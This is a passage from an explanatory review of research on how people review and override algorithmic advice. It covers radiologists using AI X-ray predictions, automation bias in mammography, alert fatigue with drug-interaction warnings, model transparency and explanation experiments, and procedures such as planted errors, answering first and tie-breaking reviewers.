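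Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every estimate with the pooled opinion of five specialists who had seen both the image and the history. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on the ranking measure used for bail tools, where guessing scores 0.5. Optimally combining its prediction with a radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88.

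Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the estimates on average, even though seeing them moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved estimates when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, but made them worse when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist would otherwise have confidently ruled the condition out.

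To explain how accurate advice can make an expert worse, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is how many times more probable its prediction is when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not. A radiologist who combines everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. A prediction that is ten times as probable when the condition is present should multiply the odds of the condition by ten, provided it is new information, but these radiologists multiplied them by about 1.8.

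The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same image. Giving the AI too little weight would only have made its help smaller, since even a small move toward the right estimate is an improvement. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI then gives 30%. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But if the AI normally gives much higher figures for X-rays with such a shadow, 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, while correct updating would have lowered them.

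The model describes the radiologists' answers, not their reasoning, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. Even so, the model explains why the advice brought no gain on average. In the quarter of assessments where the model implied that advice should help, the gap between the radiologists' answers and the specialists' verdict shrank by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other three quarters, the gap grew by 0.03 to 0.04, which almost exactly cancelled the gain.

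Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist did with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy involved a radiologist in about half of cases if a missed diagnosis was considered serious enough, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the AI. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, it would be worth having them work with the AI on many more cases.

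This division of labour would largely abolish the override, because whoever received a case would decide it. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, which the Radiological Society of North America announced (RSNA 2025). The editorial shows that the idea has support within the profession, but it is not independent evidence, because Rajpurkar worked on both the research and the editorial.

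The case for separation depends on how good this AI was, and it was a research model that read only images. A tool that also used clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage somewhat. The five specialists whose judgments served as the standard may also have been wrong, although the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer. Giving cases to the AI alone would also mean that no radiologist was looking at them if the system began to fail. The heart-sound experiment suggests that human review offers less protection than it seems to, but not that it is worthless.

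### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists at three levels of experience to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the 27 radiologists saw 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

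Wrong suggestions hurt every group, but the most experienced readers resisted them best. The 2025 experiment *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper difference. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), and in some cases the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
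|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each of the brain-scan percentages is based on only 30 ratings, so it is uncertain whether the most experienced readers, who seemed unaffected by the AI's errors, really were. False alarms may also be easier to catch than missed cancers, because the reader can inspect and reject a harmless feature that the AI has marked, but a missed cancer has no mark to draw her attention.

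A newer mammography study, reported in the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, tested errors of the second type. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated less often and for less time in these cases, so they may have missed cancers because they stopped searching, rather than because they saw something suspicious and deferred to the AI.

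How hard an output is to check seems to matter outside radiology too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that clinicians defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy below the level achieved without AI.

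These experiments probably exaggerate how often wrong advice leads to a wrong diagnosis in practice, because researchers include many errors to study them. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. But the high error rate also gave readers more chances to notice that something was wrong. A radiologist who sees one error in several hundred scans may be less prepared for it.

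### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software interrupts a doctor with a warning when, for example, two drugs may interact dangerously. She can change the prescription or dismiss the warning and continue, and hospitals record a dismissal as an override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, reviewed 44 studies of such warnings and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

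A high override rate would be harmless if doctors dismissed only the warnings that did not matter. The share of overrides that researchers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another, which is too wide a range to support a general verdict. The studies may have covered very different warnings or judged overrides by different standards. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, another systematic review, describes the benefit of interaction-checking software to patients as unproven.

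Hospitals also count as overrides some decisions that hardly depart from the warning's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 warnings in 2020. Their most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27.1%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. By their own account, these doctors kept the drug and followed the advice. But a reason entered to get past a warning is weak evidence that the doctor did the monitoring.

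*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, a 2025 study of a hospital's customised software, found that many warnings were right about the drugs but irrelevant to the patient. For instance, a warning about two drugs may be medically sound but of little use if the patient has taken both safely for years.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 warnings should lead to a different prescription, and that checking each warning properly takes half a minute. A doctor who checks all 1,000 spends more than eight hours finding the 50. If she dismisses every warning unread, she makes the right decision 95% of the time, and her experience will seem to confirm that the warnings are useless. But if missing a serious interaction does 100 times as much harm as changing a prescription needlessly, dismissing warnings does more harm than good unless more than 99% of the dismissals are right, so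 her habit is harmful even though she is usually right.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* gives the usual definition of *alert fatigue*, in which a doctor responds less and less to a type of warning as she sees it repeatedly. In terms of signal detection theory, a doctor who demands stronger evidence before changing a prescription has only raised her threshold, which may be reasonable when most warnings are irrelevant. Once she stops reading the warnings, she also loses sensitivity, the ability to tell valid warnings from false alarms. Fatigue from one type of warning may also reduce her responses to others.

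If designers set the software to catch more dangerous drug combinations, it will usually produce more false alarms as well. Even a warning that is useful by itself can do harm by making doctors less likely to read the next one. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a 2026 review, concludes from earlier work that choosing the threshold for a warning matters as much as having an accurate database.

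Fatigue is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to poor warnings. At two large American medical centres, doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Their attention may have declined, or the warnings may have become less relevant. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of fatigue across studies, and an override rate cannot serve as one because either cause would make it high.

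Doctors dismiss fewer warnings when the warnings are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* counted responses to warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Doctors overrode 60% of warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before and about 4% for patients who had not. A patient's past experience with a drug is relevant, but it does not prove that the next course will be safe.

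A hospital can also make some warnings harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital's prescription checks, found that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, compared with 54.2% for ordinary warnings and 1% for simple reminders. The levels covered different kinds of mistake, so these figures do not isolate the effect of making an alert mandatory. The study recommends reserving mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient should not take at all. Making every alert mandatory would stop doctors from dismissing valid warnings, but also from overriding false ones.

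### Why clinicians make both mistakes

Clinicians who accept a wrong diagnosis and those who dismiss a valid warning may both be responding to the system's general record instead of the case in front of them. They learn to accept the output of a diagnostic tool that is usually right, including its errors, and to dismiss warnings that are usually irrelevant, including the few that matter.

Accepting a diagnostic suggestion also saves the doctor work on a question she has not yet settled, whereas the easier response to a drug warning is to dismiss it and continue with a decision she has already made. Telling clinicians in general to be more sceptical of software could therefore help with diagnoses but make them dismiss valid warnings even more often.

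Clinicians may accept some of a tool's results and override others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists as their American health system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI flags a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious area marked. Otherwise the scan keeps its place. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

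The radiologists may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because they measured agreement between the radiologists and the AI and had no independent diagnosis for most patients. Death rates barely changed after the AI was introduced, but they are too crude to show whether individual overrides were right. Follow-up scans do not settle the question either. Some patients returned for a scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of these new scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The original clot may have cleared with treatment, or it may never have existed.

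The radiologists seem to have disagreed with the AI for different reasons, judging by how they used its alerts. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts to open a preview accepted 91% of the positive results. Those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most often both accepted 81%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the AI, while those who hovered most often were examining its findings closely.

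## Does understanding the model make overrides better?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* that regulators have called for AI models to come with explanations so that people can catch their mistakes. But an explanation that only makes people more trusting or more suspicious will change how often they override the model without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

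### Seeing the whole model

The best-known test of transparency is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), for which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple model, which multiplied each of an apartment's features by a fixed weight and added the results. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used only bathrooms and square footage, and another used eight features. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two versions gave the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in people's answers came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

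In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. The researchers chose the last two apartments to expose a flaw in the model, which did not account for how many bathrooms an apartment had relative to its bedrooms. The final apartment, which they invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

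Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model. On the invented apartment, people who saw the weights deviated less from the inflated price than people who did not.

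Participants answered with a price rather than a yes or no, so this experiment has no strict catch rate. The closest equivalents are how far people moved away from a badly wrong prediction, for catching an error, and how far they moved away from a good one, for a false override. By these measures, transparency made people worse at catching errors and did not reduce their false overrides. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave the same results.

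Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes, information overload and anchoring. People looking at a screen full of weights may overlook an odd apartment. Anchoring could arise because participants who saw the weights could guess the model's inflated price fairly well, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who could not see the weights seem to have assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed it would predict a lower price, which gave them a better starting point.

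The researchers proposed these causes after the third experiment, designed to measure how far people shift their estimates towards a model's advice. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference to how well they corrected its errors. The researchers designed the fourth experiment to test their explanation. It left out the guessing step, which removed the anchor, yet people who saw the weights still corrected the errors less, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and the remaining gap between visible and hidden weights was small enough to be due to chance.

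This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The warning also asked people to take the layout into account, so some may have lowered their estimates because of the instruction rather than because they had noticed anything. Participants received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to work through the weights. Experts with more at stake might use the weights better.

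The weights did help the researchers, however, who saw that the model put a very high value on bathrooms and designed apartments it would get wrong. The participants were shown the same weight but mostly failed to draw the same conclusion. Transparency may help people who have plenty of time to look for a model's weaknesses, even if it hinders people who are reviewing one case after another.

### Explanations of a single answer

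A system can explain a single answer instead of showing the whole model. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that, on average, people did no better or worse when the AI gave an explanation. They suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. The average could still hide opposite effects, for instance if explanations lead people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some types of AI than others.

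Jabbour and colleagues tested the effects of good and bad advice separately. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

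| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Explanations recovered about two of the eleven percentage points that clinicians lost with the biased model, but their true effect could range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, but gives little support to the idea that explanations protect clinicians from a biased model.

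The explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who recognised this could have ignored the prediction and relied on her diagnosis. But Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may have had no reason to take the highlighting as a sign of a fault. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians need more practice with such explanations, or that highlighting part of an image is a poor way to explain what a model is doing.

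Another weakness of the highlighting is that even when it is good, it saves the clinician little diagnostic work. It shows where the model's evidence is, but she must still work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

In a similar experiment with brain scans, explanations also added almost nothing to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and then with explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the explanations always came last, practice might account for this small gain.

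Some studies in the review measured whether people liked or trusted an explanation. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated highlighted images highly for understandability and trustworthiness. An institution could easily take such ratings as evidence that its reviewers are better equipped, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were badly misled despite seeing explanations.

An explanation can also give the case both for and against an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies, by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Si and colleagues (2023), as evidence that such explanations make people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. The catch rate and the false override rate rise together, as they would if people simply became more suspicious. Whether accuracy improves then depends on how often the algorithm is right.

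### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether using an explanation is worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How often people accepted wrong answers depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much they stood to earn. In some conditions, explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

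A simplified version of the argument shows how this could happen. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *b* the benefit of catching an error and *k* the cost of a check, and assume that a check always finds an error if there is one. Checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − *a*)*b* > *k*

Suppose catching an error is worth ten minutes of a reviewer's time and the algorithm is 90% accurate. A check is then worth one minute on average. If checking takes three minutes, she will sensibly accept every answer unchecked. If an explanation cuts the check to 30 seconds, she should check everything, and her catch rate could go from zero to 100% with no false overrides. An explanation that leaves the check at three minutes would not change what she does, however well it described the algorithm.

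By the same calculation, checking becomes less worthwhile as the algorithm improves. At 98% accuracy, a check is worth only 12 seconds, so the reviewer would skip even the 30-second one. To keep her checking, an employer would have to cut the check to under 12 seconds or reward her more for the errors she found.

*Understanding a model* means being able to say how it reaches its outputs or to predict what they will be. *Verifying an output* means establishing whether that particular answer is right. People can do either without the other. Anyone can verify a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to the exit, without knowing how the AI found it. The participants who saw the two-feature apartment model could predict its outputs but failed to correct an absurd one, and a bail judge who can add up a defendant's risk score by hand still can't check whether the defendant will return to court.

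The maze results may not apply to tasks where no explanation can make the answer checkable. Even when an explanation can do so, people have to notice that checking has become easy. The main argument does seem to hold outside mazes, since the law students reviewing debt cases also gained most where their assistant saved them from searching a long file.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the parts of an explanation separately in a more realistic task. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, it was more accurate than the average human rater (87.7% against 75.1%). On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it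 was no more accurate than the average rater, and only 60.5% of its verdicts were right.

The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's work to separate groups of about 70 raters each. The results below are for those 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
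| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Clearly worse |
| Two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the quotations did not see the AI's verdict, so they had nothing to override. But for scoring, the only possible answers were "accurate" and "inaccurate", so the table gives the share of sentences on which they disagreed with the AI. Quotations cut disagreement with its right verdicts from 28.7% to 20.7%, while disagreement with its wrong verdicts stayed about the same. This is equivalent to a lower false override rate with no loss in the catch rate.

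Adding the reasoning and the verdicts made raters disagree with the AI even less often when it was right, about 14% of the time, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. These effects roughly cancelled out, so this group was not significantly more accurate overall than the raters who had no help. This could also explain why explanations seem to make no difference in pooled results.

The reason the quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong is less certain. A program checked that each quotation appeared on the web page, and an accurate quotation can be useful even if the AI misread it. But the AI chose which quotations to show, and leaving out the one contrary source could mislead even a careful reader. The raters received warnings that the evidence might be insufficient or untrustworthy. Jain and colleagues also note that they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was wrong,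 and did not separate cases in which the evidence was also misleading.

The advantage disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and those who saw quotations no longer did significantly better. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters. Some of the unaided raters' improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. A result from beginners may not hold for experienced staff, who can find the evidence themselves and have more correct judgements to lose by deferring to the AI.

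### Knowing what the model leaves out

A reviewer who can't verify an algorithm's answer may still have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. To use that information properly, she has to know that the answer doesn't already reflect it.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied this in experiments on forecasting demand for products. They suspected that people combine an algorithm's forecast with their own in a fixed proportion, regardless of whether they have useful private information about the product in question. If *A* is the algorithm's forecast, *O* the person's own and *w* the weight she gives to the algorithm, her final forecast is

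*wA* + (1 − *w*)*O*

with the same *w* every time. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting.

Always giving equal weight to both forecasts fails because it ignores whether the merchant has information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. For the first, she has no private information and guesses 120. The best forecast is probably close to 100, so averaging moves her too far from the algorithm, to 110. For the second, she knows that a planned promotion will sell another 40 units and that the algorithm has no data on promotions. Her own forecast of 140 is right, but averaging keeps her too close to the algorithm, at 120.

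Telling her to trust the algorithm more would help with the first product and hurt with the second. She could use a different *w* for each, but it would be better to start from the algorithm's 100 and add only the effect of information it lacks.

In the first experiment, participants made forecasts for 20 products and mostly behaved as the researchers had predicted, which made their errors 20% to 61% larger. In the second, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, although they still did not know how it combined them. In the third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34%.

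Of the kinds of understanding tested in these studies, knowing the model's inputs came closest to improving overrides directly. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people who saw a list of the inputs became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm and by how much, which is more than a change in how often they departed from it.

A list of inputs helped in the forecasting experiments, whereas showing a model's weights did harm in the apartment experiments. Private information probably explains part of the difference. People who had the two-feature apartment model knew six facts that it left out, but those facts were of little use, since a model with all eight features was hardly more accurate. In the forecasting experiments, private information was sometimes valuable. The list was also much simpler to use than a table of weights, because participants only had to check whether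 a fact was on it.

However, a reviewer has to judge correctly how much her extra fact matters. Hiring managers who overruled a test had information about applicants that the test did not capture, and still hired people who left sooner. If a manager believes that a confident interview predicts a long stay, learning that the algorithm ignores interviews may only encourage her to override it.

A list of inputs also doesn't show a judge everything the algorithm accounts for. A model may have no data on mental illness but use past missed court dates, which partly reflect it. A judge who then adds the full effect of a defendant's illness would count some of it twice. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made a similar mistake, although they knew both readings came from the same image.

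### Knowing how often and where it fails

Some systems give an overall accuracy, and others give a confidence figure for each answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence did not significantly change results on average. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence accepted more wrong verdicts than they would have reached alone, even though the confidence figures were fairly accurate and were low for all the sentences in question.

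One reason may be that reviewers misjudge themselves as well as the AI. Agarwal and Moehring (2025), who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, studied how people use AI predictions in fact-checking. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they lacked confidence in the AI. Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is therefore fixes only the smaller part of the problem, and they would also need to learn how often they themselves are right.

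An institution can use the same confidence figures without asking the reviewer to interpret them. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 62% and gave the rest to people. This was right 89.3% of the time, or 91.3% when the people also saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In both versions, several people judged each sentence and the majority answer counted, so an office with one reviewer per case should expect lower accuracy.

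Agarwal and Moehring also recommend automating the cases in which the AI is confident and giving the rest to people, along with its predictions. They found that once the cases were divided this way, showing people the predictions produced a negligible gain. This is compatible with the larger gain Jain and colleagues measured, because their raters received evidence they could read for themselves instead of a verdict.

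Confidence figures do not identify the kinds of cases in which a model fails. The red warning in the apartment experiment is a small test of whether that knowledge helps. People who saw the warning that an apartment was unusual corrected the model's error more than people who did not, even though the warning did not explain how the model worked. Jain and colleagues also cite Pinski and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people and AI are more likely to do better together than either alone if people are trained in the strengths and weaknesses of both.

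Such a warning is possible only if someone has already found the weakness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. That could work for apartments unlike any in the data. But the clinicians' biased model made errors on patients over 80, who are common in hospitals, so a second model would probably have missed many of them.

### How much does a reviewer have to understand?

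People can sometimes usefully overrule a model without understanding it. The raters who read quotations without seeing the AI's reasoning did better than those who saw the reasoning. The hotline screeners in Allegheny County often made up for wrong risk scores without an explanation of how the tool had produced them. In both cases, people could consult the facts that the answer was supposed to rest on.

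Understanding a model also has its uses. Knowing a model's inputs helped forecasters decide when to depart from it, and knowing its weights let researchers predict where it would fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that policymakers may also demand openness to make sure that a court's model does not use race or a stand-in for it. An auditor can check that once for everybody, which is better than asking each judge to check it again in the few minutes before a hearing.

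These experiments better fit the narrower claim that a reviewer needs a practical way to check the model's answer and needs to know what the model leaves out. This claim also helps specify what the condition of *epistemic access* requires, which Sterz and colleagues left open. To catch wrong outputs, a reviewer would mainly need to know the facts of the case and the limits of the model, and much less about how the model computes its answer.

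The evidence for the narrower claim is thin. The quotations helped beginners for a limited time, and the forecasting experiments took place online with private information that the researchers had arranged. None of these experiments gave people both a way to check the answer and a list of what the model omitted, so it is unknown whether having both helps more than having one. A reviewer who can check the answer fully may not need the list. A bail judge needs it more, because she can check the facts behind a prediction but not the prediction itself.

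## Why do reviewers misjudge, and which procedures help?

Even when an algorithm's answer is easy to check, the reviewer has to make the effort, and the more accurate the algorithm, the less often checking finds an error. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that an accurate tool can therefore lead to worse decisions than an inaccurate one.

In a simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer can either accept the tool's answer or make the effort to find the right answer herself. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if the tool is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If the tool is right 75% of the time, she checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, she checks nothing and is wrong in 15% of cases. The model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, which Dell'Acqua accepts is unrealistic. He expects the same tension between the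 tool's accuracy and the reviewer's effort if effort only improves her chances of being right. The assumption also leads to his surprising result that algorithm aversion can only make decisions more accurate. If checking never fails, people who distrust the tool too much waste effort but make no extra mistakes.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software engineering post, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew the right answer even for applicants the recruiters rejected. One group worked alone. The others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and he told them how accurate their tool was. The first 12 applications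 were practice, with feedback after each, and the remaining 32 counted.

Recruiters working alone were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 75% for those using a tool that was 75% accurate and about 74% for those using one that was 85% accurate. The one-point gap between the two groups with tools could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the less accurate tool also scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, but this result was borderline. The evidence about effort is stronger. Recruiters with the less accurate tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 or 20 seconds in the other groups, though they did not click on measurably more of the information.

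These results do not fit well with the paper's title, which suggests that recruiters fell asleep. Recruiters with a tool that was 85% accurate overrode about a quarter of its recommendations and ended up about 11 percentage points less accurate than if they had accepted them all. At those rates, only about three in ten of their overrides can have corrected a mistake. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was more than 99% accurate overrode it about 15% of the time, and the more experienced ones gained less from the tool.

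Dell'Acqua suggests that an employer might do better with a less accurate tool, or with one designed to keep people attentive. In his experiment, the less accurate tool made recruiters spend about 50% longer on each application, yet they were no more accurate than the tool alone, so an employer would have gained far more by following the 85%-accurate tool. He also proposes stronger incentives, but he did not vary the accuracy bonus of up to $20 that recruiters could earn, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger one would help.

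### Planted errors and audits

An employer could also plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security software similarly inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The case for planting errors when people review an algorithm's recommendations is mostly indirect. Caruso and colleagues' review of visual search found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, which suggests that making errors more common would help. But participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment still missed many errors when every recommendation was wrong.

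Planting errors can also make a reviewer too suspicious. Suppose Ines again reviews 1,000 recommendations from a 98%-accurate algorithm. Her most accurate policy was to make about two overrides and catch one of the 20 errors. If her employer plants another 80 errors, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by about ten to one instead of 49 to one, so her most accurate policy is to override more readily. She would then catch about six of the 20 real errors but also overturn about 13 right answers. Unless the planted errors also make her look more carefully, the employer gains only if missing an error does roughly three times as much harm as overturning a right answer.

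The clearest advantage of planting false recommendations is that the employer knows which ones they are, so it can calculate how often reviewers catch them without waiting for outcomes that may never become visible. For a prediction such as a bail score, this rate would measure only whether the judge notices falsified scores, not whether she can tell when a genuine score will prove wrong. Someone would also have to intercept her decision before it affected a real defendant.

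Auditors can instead re-examine a sample of finished decisions. Worledge and colleagues did this with real requests for default judgment and found some that the Los Angeles court should have refused. This shows that an audit can find failures of review, but not that court staff would have reviewed the requests more carefully if they had expected an audit.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If reviewers accept wrong answers because they start from the machine's answer, one remedy is to make them think first, an approach called cognitive forcing. The best-known test of it is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Depending on the version, participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask to see it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw a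 recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced this overreliance most, and the procedures mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Answering first does not always help, and the doctors and students in the heart-sound experiment gained nothing from it. It may also anchor reviewers to their own answer. A reviewer who has written down "no fracture" may look for reasons to keep that answer when the AI disagrees, even if the AI is right.

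### Letting a second person break ties

An institution can avoid both anchors by never asking anyone to respond to the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied such a procedure in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment decides it. Overriding the AI therefore takes two people who independently reach the opposite answer.

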